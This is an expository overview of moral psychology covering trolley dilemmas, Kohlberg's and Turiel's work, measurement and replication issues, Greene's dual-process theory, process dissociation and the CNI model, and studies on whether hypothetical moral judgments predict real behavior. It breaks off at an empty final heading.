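# How people make moral judgments: intuition, reasoning and cultural variation

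## What moral psychology studies and how it measures moral judgment

Moral psychology is the study of how people think, feel and reason about right and wrong, and of what moves them to act well or badly. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and neuroscientists work in it. Its questions include how people form moral judgments and how those judgments influence behavior (May, 2012, *Empirical Work in Moral Psychology*). In this literature, a moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act, a person or a practice is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Researchers collect these verdicts, usually about invented cases, then alter one detail of the case to see whether the verdicts change.

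Moral psychology asks a descriptive question. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes the normative use of the word "morality", for what actually is good or bad, from the descriptive use, for what people consider good or bad and how this affects their lives. A finding that nine in ten people approve of eating meat describes those people but doesn't settle whether eating meat is right. Descriptive findings can still matter to normative questions. Someone who learned that their verdict on a case depended on the color of the paper it was printed on would have some reason to trust that verdict less.

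The word "moral" has a second ambiguity. It can mean the opposite of immoral, or it can distinguish moral matters from matters of taste, custom, law or prudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* takes this point from the philosopher William Frankena and adds that psychologists sometimes confuse the two senses, as if showing that a judgment is a moral one also showed that it is true. Research on the moral domain, the set of matters that a person or culture treats as moral, uses the word in the second sense, so the domain can include cruel or mistaken judgments as well as wise ones.

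### Two ethical theories and two trolley cases

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham set out in the eighteenth century. Utilitarianism holds that the best act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Deontology is the view that people have duties beyond producing good results, so some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Immanuel Kant, its central figure, held that one must never treat a person merely as a means.

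Psychologists have mostly studied the contrast using two stories about a runaway trolley. The philosopher Philippa Foot invented the original story, about the trolley's driver, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the two versions that later researchers used.

In the switch case, you are walking beside a trolley track. The trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. Five workmen are on the track ahead and cannot get off in time. You are next to a switch that will turn the trolley onto a spur, where there is one workman, who cannot get off either. If you throw the switch, the trolley will kill him instead of the five.

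In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and you are standing on a bridge over the track between the trolley and the men. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. A very large man is leaning over the railing next to you. If you push him onto the track, the trolley will hit him and stop, killing him but saving the five.

Both cases trade one life for five, but Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, and she reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said pushing would be wrong. She doubted the Kantian explanation for this difference, which is that the person who pushes needs the large man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the switch would save the five even if the lone workman weren't there. She tested this explanation with a variant in which the spur loops back to the main track and only the workman's body keeps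 the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him too, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made so large a moral difference. She proposed instead that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt.

Psychologists borrowed the cases to find out what produces the verdicts. They use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. They call approving of the harm a "utilitarian judgment" and rejecting it a "deontological judgment". The labels describe the answer, whatever the reasoning behind it, and they match the philosophical theories only loosely. Thomson, for example, argued from rights, which is a deontological approach, but still approved of throwing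 the switch.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, show that counting participants' answers is not enough to establish how they reasoned. If half the participants in a trolley dilemma throw the switch and half do not, half of them may have reasoned as utilitarians. The same split would also appear if everyone had answered at random, had thought about what a virtuous person would do, or had reasoned in the same way but often made mistakes.

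### Kohlberg, Turiel and the challenge from India

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists who studied morality focused on reasoning, and largely on how it develops in children. Lawrence Kohlberg, who built on Jean Piaget's observations of children at play, was the dominant figure. His best-known interview question is about a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer (reprinted in full in Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011, *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*). A druggist has a drug that might save her, which cost him $200 and which he sells for $2,000. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done so, and why.

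Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave for their moral judgments into six stages, grouped into three levels. Two people who disagreed about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife could therefore be at the same stage. At the preconventional level, people reason from reward and punishment (Heinz will go to prison). At the conventional level, they appeal to the expectations of family and society, or to the law. At the postconventional level, they reason from principles that can be used to criticize the law itself, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

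Kohlberg held that the sequence was the same in every society, though not everyone reached the end of it. Evidence from outside Western cities posed problems for this view. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a 1985 review by John Snarey, covering 27 cultural groups, in which postconventional reasoning was absent from all eight of the tribal and village societies. They also describe a study in Ladakh, in northern India, where Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, probably because the scoring rewarded a particular way of talking rather than because the monks were less morally developed. Haidt (1992) argues in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* that the interviews partly measured the ability to talk like a moral philosopher.

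Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, suspected that children separate moral rules from conventions early, whereas Kohlberg and Piaget had supposed that young children lump all rules together as things adults enforce. From the 1970s he tested this with short stories and easier questions than Kohlberg's. In one story, a child pushes another off a swing; in another, a child calls a teacher by her first name. The interviewer asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. The child then explains why.

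The researcher classes a judgment as moral if the child says the act is wrong regardless of authority and place, and as conventional if the child says it would no longer be wrong once the rule changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results overwhelmingly fitted Turiel's prediction, and most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. They said hitting or stealing was wrong because of the harm done, and chewing gum in class was wrong because of rules, expectations or the threat of punishment.

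Turiel also concluded that morality everywhere concerns harm, justice and rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder disputed this. In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, and compared them with families in Hyde Park, a university neighborhood of Chicago. The Americans saw a rule against widows eating fish as at most an arbitrary local custom, but people in Bhubaneswar judged the act universally wrong, just as the children in Turiel's studies judged hitting. Shweder's group found the same pattern for other rules about food, dress and the roles of the sexes, and concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of mere convention.

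Haidt reports a good reply to Shweder from Turiel and his colleagues. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, that she will act on it, and that doing so will offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it wrong to insult a spouse. On this reading, the two groups share a morality of harm and differ about the facts. Turiel's group also objected that Shweder's Americans gave unusually few conventional answers, which suggests that his questions differed from Turiel's in some way that mattered. But if offending a spirit counts as harm, almost any prohibition can count as a prohibition on harm, and the claim that morality is always about harm becomes very hard to test.

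### The instruments

Haidt tried to avoid this problem by using new stories in which no one was harmed. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and uses the pieces to clean her bathroom. He presented such stories to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities and asked whether the act was wrong and whether anyone was harmed. If people who see no harm in the act still call it wrong wherever it is done, morality must involve more than harm.

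Stories of this kind, called vignettes, supply most of the evidence in the field. They let an experimenter keep a story fixed, change only whether the character meant harm or only whether anyone got hurt, and randomly assign people to the versions. But readers bring their own assumptions. Some will doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, or will imagine a victim in a story meant to have none. The question also matters. Thomson asked whether an act is permissible, while Sachdeva and colleagues print versions with the question "What do you do?" A person could think pushing the man is permissible and still be sure they would never do it. Answers to either question don't necessarily show how people would act in a real situation.

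A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how wrong someone thinks an act is, so many studies ask for a rating, say from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). Ratings pick up small shifts, but two people who both circle 5 may mean different things by it, and an average can drop from 5.0 to 4.4 while most participants still call the act wrong.

Questionnaires measure people's general moral concerns instead of their judgments of single cases. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Atari, Haidt and colleagues set out to replace in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), has 30 items. For some items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the rest, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."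 Answers to items meant to measure the same concern should correlate across respondents. This property is called internal consistency, and researchers conventionally want a value of at least 0.70.

Comparing scores across countries also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way in each group. If readers in one country take "disgusting" to refer to food and readers in another take it to refer to sex, a gap between their scores may not reflect a difference in their morals. The problem is pressing because most samples have been WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Even a questionnaire that passes these tests records what people believe about their own judgments, and they may be wrong about what causes those judgments.

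Choices in economic games have real monetary costs, unlike responses to vignettes. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. But the same choice can come from different motives. A player who offers half in the ultimatum game may care about fairness or may simply fear a refusal. The sums are also usually small, and the games measure whether people give money away, which is different from whether they judge that they ought to.

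Brain imaging, mostly functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In a 2001 experiment that Quinlan and Cohen re-examine, Joshua Greene and colleagues compared people's brain activity as they responded to dilemmas resembling the footbridge case and dilemmas resembling the switch case. Such a comparison can show where activity differs, but it cannot by itself show that the activity produced the verdict. Nor can it show that the difference comes from the one feature the experimenters had in mind, since the two sets of stories differ in many ways. Identifying the mental process is even harder because most brain regions take part in many tasks, so activity in a region that is often active during emotion is weak evidence that the person felt any.

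Lesion studies come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers compare patients who have damage to a particular region with patients who have damage elsewhere and with healthy people. If only the first group judges differently, the region probably contributes to normal judgment. But such patients are rare, so the groups are small. Damage from strokes and tumors usually crosses anatomical borders, and an injury may affect attention or general decision-making as well as any processes specific to moral judgment.

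### Effect size, preregistration and replication

Whatever the instrument, a result is usually a difference between groups, and readers need to know how big it is and whether to believe it. Suppose that people rate how wrong it is to keep a lost wallet, on the scale from 1 to 7. One group hears music while rating and averages 5.0, while the other sits in silence and averages 4.4. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average, is 1.5 in both groups. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.4, the groups overlap so much that if we pick one person at random from each, the one who heard music will be the harsher judge only about 61 times in 100.

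Now suppose the true effect is 0.4 and researchers test it with 20 people per group. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. With groups this small, the observed d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant. Fewer than one in four such studies will get a significant result, and every one that finds significantly harsher judgment with music will overstate the effect. If journals publish mainly the significant results, the published literature will overstate the effect too, even when everyone involved is honest.

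Flexible analysis makes false positives more likely. Suppose music has no effect on moral judgment, but researchers ask about five misdeeds and report whichever gives a significant result. If the five answers vary independently, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, instead of 5. The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated public plan before collecting data that states the hypothesis, the number of participants and the analysis. Readers can then tell a prediction from a pattern that someone noticed afterwards. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad vignette, and it helps only if someone compares the plan with the published paper.

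Replication means running a study again with new participants. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams follow one protocol, often after the original researchers have commented on it, and report the results however they turn out. Twenty laboratories with 100 people per group each would shrink the margin of error on d from about 0.6, in the study with 20 per group, to about 0.06, provided the effect is much the same in every laboratory. If the effect varies, the differences between laboratories may show that it depends on the language or the population. An estimate near zero with a margin that narrow rules out an effect of 0.4 under the conditions tested, while a single small study that finds no effect rules out very little.

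## Utilitarian and deontological judgments and the dual-process theory

Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. The best-known explanation is the dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene. It makes two claims, which Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, states separately:

1. Automatic negative emotions drive deontological judgments, such as the verdict that pushing the man is wrong.
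2. Controlled reasoning, the slow and effortful kind, drives utilitarian judgments.

According to the dual-process theory, the thought of shoving someone to his death provokes a strong aversion that the thought of throwing a switch does not, and the few people who approve of shoving him have overcome that aversion by reasoning.

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2012) points out in *On the Wrong Track* that either claim could be true without the other. If all moral judgments were automatic, for example, the first claim could still hold but the second would be false. Kahane also separates "automatic" from "emotional", since understanding a sentence in one's own language is automatic but needs no emotion. He distinguishes a modest version of the theory, about trolley-like cases, from a grand version about utilitarian and deontological judgments in general. Nearly all the evidence bears on the modest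 version. Greene also argues that the findings favor utilitarianism as an ethical theory, but this argument requires the grand version and additional premises.

### Brain scans and response times

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) had nine people in each of two experiments judge 60 dilemmas in an fMRI scanner. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas included pushing the man off the footbridge and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The "impersonal" ones included the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet. A third set of dilemmas, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had no moral content.

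Personal dilemmas produced more brain activity than other dilemmas in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, although one of the working-memory differences did not appear in the second experiment. This is weak evidence for the first claim, because a dilemma about killing someone in a lifeboat differs from one about a lost wallet in many other ways.

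The response times looked more informative. Greene's group expected people to take longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, because approving meant overriding their emotional reaction. The Stroop effect is similar: people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green. People did take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, and the other dilemmas showed no such gap.

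In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) showed that this result was an artifact. The personal set included several cases in which the harm had no good utilitarian rationale, and participants rejected those quickly. Suppose that in ten real dilemmas half the participants approve and half reject, all taking six seconds. Now add five cases that everyone rejects in three seconds. The average approval still takes six seconds, but the average rejection takes only 4.5, although approvals and rejections don't differ in speed within any single dilemma. When McGuire's group analyzed only the dilemmas with a real conflict, the effect disappeared. Greene accepted this, and added that his colleague Liane Young had already found the same flaw.

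He maintained that later studies had made up for the loss. In a 2004 brain-imaging study of difficult personal dilemmas, his group found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control, when people gave the utilitarian answer than when they gave the deontological one. This avoids comparing different kinds of dilemma, but the result is still a correlation.

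### Judging under load and answering twice

Interfering with people's reasoning is a better test of the second claim. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) had people judge dilemmas while doing another task. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, participants watched a stream of numerals and responded whenever a 5 appeared. If utilitarian judgments depend on controlled reasoning, the extra task should make them slower and less common.

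Cognitive load slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. Kahane notes, however, that people under load made utilitarian judgments just as often. Greene also reports that, without load, participants who gave many utilitarian answers gave them faster than their deontological ones. One would not expect this if they had to overcome an initial aversion each time. He suggests that some additional process speeds these people up.

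Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tried to record people's first answers before reasoning could change them. Participants judged each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while doing a second task, and then without either constraint. If Greene's theory is right, many people should start with a deontological answer and then correct it. Some did, but in the vast majority of cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first had been too, according to the main result as quoted in the lecture notes *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*. The same notes cite an experiment by Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo in which extreme time pressure made deontological answers less common, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Other time-pressure experiments have found fewer utilitarian answers, or no change.

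These results make it unlikely that people usually reach a utilitarian answer by slowly correcting an emotional one, though they do not rule out a role for reasoning. This is perhaps unsurprising, since it takes very little effort to see that five deaths are worse than one.

### Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage

The strongest evidence for the first claim comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes that contributes to emotional responses. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. The patients' intelligence was generally intact, but disturbing pictures barely changed the electrical conductance of their skin, a standard measure of arousal. Judging from interviews and family reports, they had also lost much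 of their empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

Everyone judged 50 scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral or the 11 impersonal ones. In 8 of the 21 personal scenarios, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups almost unanimously rejected the harm, and so did all six ventromedial patients. In each of the other 13, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, a larger share of the ventromedial patients than of the comparison groups approved. If emotion were only a result of moral judgments, the patients should have judged like everyone else.

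The odds that a ventromedial patient would approve in these 13 cases were 4.70 times those of a healthy person and 5.38 times those of a patient with other damage. Greene wrongly describes this as about five times as many utilitarian judgments. If 40 percent of healthy people approve of an action, multiplying the odds by 4.70 gives about 76 percent, which is not quite twice as many. The difference is still large, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six ventromedial patients.

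Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that Koenigs and colleagues had sorted the scenarios by emotional ratings, response times and the level of agreement among healthy people. None of these measures shows whether a utilitarian would approve of the action in a scenario. That depends on the scenario's content.

These patients also do not simply lack emotion. In the ultimatum game, they reject unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs's group attributes to poorly controlled anger. The researchers therefore explain the utilitarian judgments by too little emotion and the rejections by too much. That may well be correct, since anger and sympathy are different emotions, but it makes the theory somewhat easier to fit to whatever the patients do. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports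 that several studies have found the same excess of utilitarian judgments. It also reports that these patients judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by their outcomes, neglecting intent. They may therefore approve of sacrifice partly because outcomes dominate their moral judgments in general.

### What a single answer hides

All of these studies count yes-or-no answers, which don't show why someone approves of pushing the man. They may care a lot about saving the five, or they may not much mind killing the one. People with many psychopathic traits approve of sacrifice more often than others do, and few researchers would attribute this to unusual concern for the general welfare.

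In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. Suppose a hospital director can stop a virus only with a drug that will kill one patient. If the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, the dilemma is incongruent, because concern for outcomes favors giving the drug and aversion to killing opposes it. If the virus only causes stomach cramps, the dilemma is congruent, because both considerations oppose giving the drug. Someone who doesn't mind killing may approve of giving the drug in both cases, while someone who cares about outcomes will approve only if the virus is deadly.

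The model assumes that concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm settles it with probability D, and when neither does, the person approves of the harm. In a congruent dilemma both inclinations lead to rejection, and in an incongruent one only the second does:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and rearranging the second gives D:

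U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

A person who rejects the harm in 80 percent of congruent dilemmas and 50 percent of incongruent ones has U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. A second person who also rejects half of the incongruent harms but 95 percent of the congruent ones has U = 0.45 and D = 0.91. The two would get the same score in an ordinary trolley study, although the second is higher on both inclinations. In studies using process dissociation, people who tend to reflect more have likewise scored higher on both.

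### The CNI model and the effect of giving reasons

Process dissociation also does not distinguish following a moral norm from preferring inaction. In trolley cases the utilitarian answer is to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing, so a person who simply prefers not to get involved will look like a deontologist. In 2017, Gawronski and several colleagues added a third quantity, a general preference for inaction. Their CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng (2024) review in *Beyond Trolleyology*, estimates this preference (I) along with sensitivity to consequences (C) and to moral norms (N). It requires dilemmas in which a norm calls for action as well as ones in which a norm forbids it. In the hospital story, for instance, a norm might call for the director to save an infected patient by taking her out of quarantine, at the risk of spreading the virus.

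Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used the model to find out what reflection does. In their first experiment, 165 Americans judged 48 dilemmas, 12 of each kind. Half of them had instructions to go with their gut reaction. The other half had instructions to think about reasons that would justify their answers. These are the average numbers of actions they approved of, out of 12:

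| Kind of dilemma | Gut reaction | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | 5.27 | 5.06 |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | 3.11 | 2.77 |
| Norm calls for acting, benefits exceed costs | 9.39 | 9.82 |
| Norm calls for acting, costs exceed benefits | 6.72 | 7.63 |

Simple arithmetic roughly recovers the parameters. In the gut-reaction group, better consequences raised the number of actions approved by 2.16 where a norm forbade acting and by 2.67 where one called for it. The average, 2.4 out of 12, gives C = 0.20. Changing the norm from forbidding action to calling for it raised the number approved by an average of 3.9 out of 12, or 0.32. In the model, norms can determine only the answers that consequences do not, so dividing 0.32 by 1 − C gives N = 0.40. The same steps for the other group give C = 0.19 and N = 0.49.

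Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms (d = 0.54) and had no significant effect on their sensitivity to consequences. The groups barely differ in the top row of the table, which has the structure of a trolley problem, so a traditional study would have missed the effect on norms. It appeared again in two preregistered experiments, with 249 undergraduates and 503 British adults (d = 0.36 in both). The British experiment included a third group, who took a moment to think about their gut reactions. They were no more sensitive to norms than people who simply followed their gut reactions. What people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought, since response times hardly differed between the groups.

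This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deontological judgments are the automatic ones. The people thinking about reasons also knew that they would have to explain themselves at the end, so they may have chosen answers that are easier to defend to a stranger. But even then, they would have reached their deontological answers by reflection.

When Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies on reflection, they found that reflection had a correlation of 0.08 with sensitivity to consequences and 0.12 with sensitivity to norms. Both correlations are very small, and Greene's theory does not predict the larger one. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences. If anything, people with these traits care slightly less than others about the greater good.

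### Approving of sacrifice and caring about everyone

Kahane objects, more basically, that people who approve of pushing the man are mostly not judging as utilitarians would. A utilitarian thinks you must push him, but when a survey lets people distinguish between what is required and what is merely permitted, those who approve almost always say that pushing is permitted. Utilitarianism also implies that you should push him to save just two people, or to make enough others sufficiently happier, and Kahane predicted that very few people would agree. He thinks those who approve of pushing hold the much more ordinary view that there is reason to reduce harm and that this reason is sometimes strong enough to make a killing permissible.

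Kahane also explains the role of controlled reasoning differently. He argues that people deliberate when they are considering an answer that goes against their intuitions, whichever moral theory it fits. For example, Kant's view that one may not lie even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding is deontological, but most people find it very counterintuitive. Kahane cites a brain-imaging study by his own group in which intuitive judgments had similar neural correlates whether they were utilitarian or deontological, and so did counterintuitive judgments.

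Utilitarianism also demands that people give the welfare of distant strangers the same weight as that of friends and family, which trolley problems don't test. Kahane and his colleagues later built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure willingness to harm and impartial concern separately. Its Instrumental Harm subscale measures how willing people say they are to accept harming some in order to help more, and its Impartial Beneficence subscale measures how much they say they care about the well-being of everyone, however distant. The researchers found that people who gave more utilitarian answers to trolley-type dilemmas scored higher on Instrumental Harm but not reliably higher on Impartial Beneficence.

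The CNI studies support part of this. Across six of them, Gawronski and Ng found that people with high Instrumental Harm scores were much less sensitive to norms (r = −0.44) but not significantly more sensitive to consequences. But Impartial Beneficence correlated significantly only with a slightly weaker preference for inaction (r = −0.14), not with sensitivity to consequences. Either people who profess impartial concern don't apply it to these dilemmas, or the dilemmas are a poor way to detect it.

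### Hidden assumptions and Greene's revision

Quinlan and Cohen, who object to inferring people's reasoning from their answers, argue that the inference takes three assumptions:

- **Exclusivity:** people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning.
- **Prescriptiveness:** each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer.
- **Infallibility:** nobody makes mistakes in carrying it out.

Some researchers argue that process dissociation and the CNI model depend on versions of the same assumptions. One of these is infallibility, the assumption that people never give a response by mistake, and violating it can seriously distort the results. A perfect utilitarian with no aversion to harm as such, who presses the wrong key one time in ten, would reject 90 percent of congruent harms and 10 percent of incongruent ones. Process dissociation would then give U = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and D = 0.10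 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50, so this person would appear to have a substantial deontological inclination because of key-press errors alone.

Gawronski and Ng have a partial reply, since they present C, N and I as descriptions of patterns in people's answers and make no claim about the mental processes behind them. That defends the model, but it also means a high C score isn't evidence of reasoning. The dual-process theory is falsifiable, contrary to what Quinlan and Cohen claim. It predicted that utilitarian answers would take longer, that cognitive load would make them rarer, and that people would usually reach them by correcting a first response. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and none has held up well.

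De Neys argued in 2023 that psychologists should stop assigning one kind of answer to fast thinking and another to slow thinking. Greene replied in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that he found the case compelling for sacrificial dilemmas and agreed that his theory needs revision. He still holds that these dilemmas engage two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, mainly because of the lesion studies.

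Those studies support the emotional process better than the rational one. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, and found the reverse of the ventromedial pattern. These patients approved of sacrifice less often than healthy people, and their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal during the task. Stronger emotion therefore goes with less approval, as the first claim predicts, at least for trolley-like cases. But people can also reach deontological answers by thinking about reasons, so emotion cannot be their only source. The lesion studies also do not show that utilitarian answers require effortful reasoning. The best experimental evidence for that claim is still that a distracting task slows utilitarian answers down.

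## Whether moral judgments predict what people do

Nearly all the evidence on the dual-process theory comes from people's answers to imagined dilemmas. Someone who says they would push the man off the bridge might freeze if they were really there. How much this matters depends on what the dilemmas are for, which psychologists disagree about.

### The case against sacrificial dilemmas

Christopher Bauman and colleagues made the best-known case against the dilemmas in 2014. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, they argued that the dilemmas lack three kinds of realism: participants don't take them seriously (experimental realism), they resemble nothing in everyday life (mundane realism), and they may not engage the same mental processes as real moral situations (psychological realism). Bauman's group noted that people often find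 the footbridge case funny, unlike a real killing.

The stories also include facts that nobody on a bridge could know, such as that the man's body will stop the trolley and that the five won't jump clear. Everyone involved is a stranger, whereas most real moral decisions concern people we know and will see again. Some sacrificial choices are more realistic. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, mentions a vaccine that will harm a few people and save many more, and a doctor in an overburdened hospital who turns away one difficult patient to treat several others.

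The main defense of trolley dilemmas is that artificial cases isolate causes. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is useful for studying how vision works, but nobody expects it to predict who has sharp eyesight. In their view, researchers need to explain why the same person approves of the switch but rejects the push, and this pattern would be just as interesting if everyone gave identical answers. This is a good defense of using the dilemmas to study how moral judgment works, but it doesn't support treating a participant's answers as a measure of character.

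### Mice, meals and tuberculosis patients

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether answers to moral dilemmas predict behavior. Students at Ghent University in Belgium first rated how appropriate the utilitarian option was in ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

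Eighty-four percent of the students facing real mice pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of those who imagined it. The earlier ratings predicted what students said they would do, but did not significantly predict what they did. In the hypothetical group, each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise an average student's probability of pressing from 66 to about 81 percent. In the real group, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise the probability from 84 to about 88 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Students with stronger psychopathic traits gave higher ratings on paper, but these traits did not predict who pressed the button. Students who had approved of sacrifice on paper did press the button sooner, doubt themselves less and feel less uncomfortable.

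Several critics replied. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference between the groups directly, it was not significant, though the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their data could not settle the question.

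Plunkett and Greene reanalyzed the data by subtracting each student's rating of one option from their rating of the other, since the students had rated the utilitarian and deontological options separately. The difference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of real choices (p = .077). Bostyn and Roets objected that a student who finds both options fine gets the same difference score as one who finds both appalling. Whoever is right about the statistics, a strong relationship should have shown up in both analyses.

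Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, had found the opposite shift. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. Fewer people intervened when the meals were real. Bostyn and Roets answered that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, so participants were taking away a benefit rather than inflicting pain. Colman's group also doubted that students who had heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake, would believe these shocks were real. Only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain no shock was coming, and excluding them did not change the results. But there was still a lot of doubt, as the average student had been 55 percent sure.

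Michał Białek and colleagues accepted the findings but argued that hypothetical dilemmas are still useful, because few of us will ever face such a choice but we often judge people who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed.

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) ran a version with human lives at stake instead of mice, and without deception. They arranged a donation that would cure five tuberculosis patients in one Indian state, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it, saving an expected three lives. The choice was hypothetical for some participants and had a 10 percent chance of being carried out for others. In both groups, about a quarter declined to redirect the donation.

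These are the percentages who acted to reduce the total harm:

| Study | Harm | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and colleagues | Shocks to mice | 66 | 84 |
| Colman and colleagues, British sample | Lost meals | 91 | 80 |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese sample | Lost meals | 73 | 49 |
| Bénabou and colleagues | Deaths from tuberculosis | about 75 | about 75 |

Hypothetical answers don't differ from real choices in a consistent direction, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct them. Bénabou's group also had the same 593 people play eleven other games with real stakes. In some, participants chose between a good result and a principle, such as not lying. In others, they chose between their own money and other people's. Trolley choices correlated at 0.16 with choices in the lying game and below 0.06 with choices in the other ten.

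Moral judgments are more likely to predict behavior when the real choice closely resembles the imagined one. In Dickinson (2026), *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier decided which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had consistently minimized deaths in the dilemmas were more likely to minimize the number of lost bonuses.

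### Shocks to human volunteers

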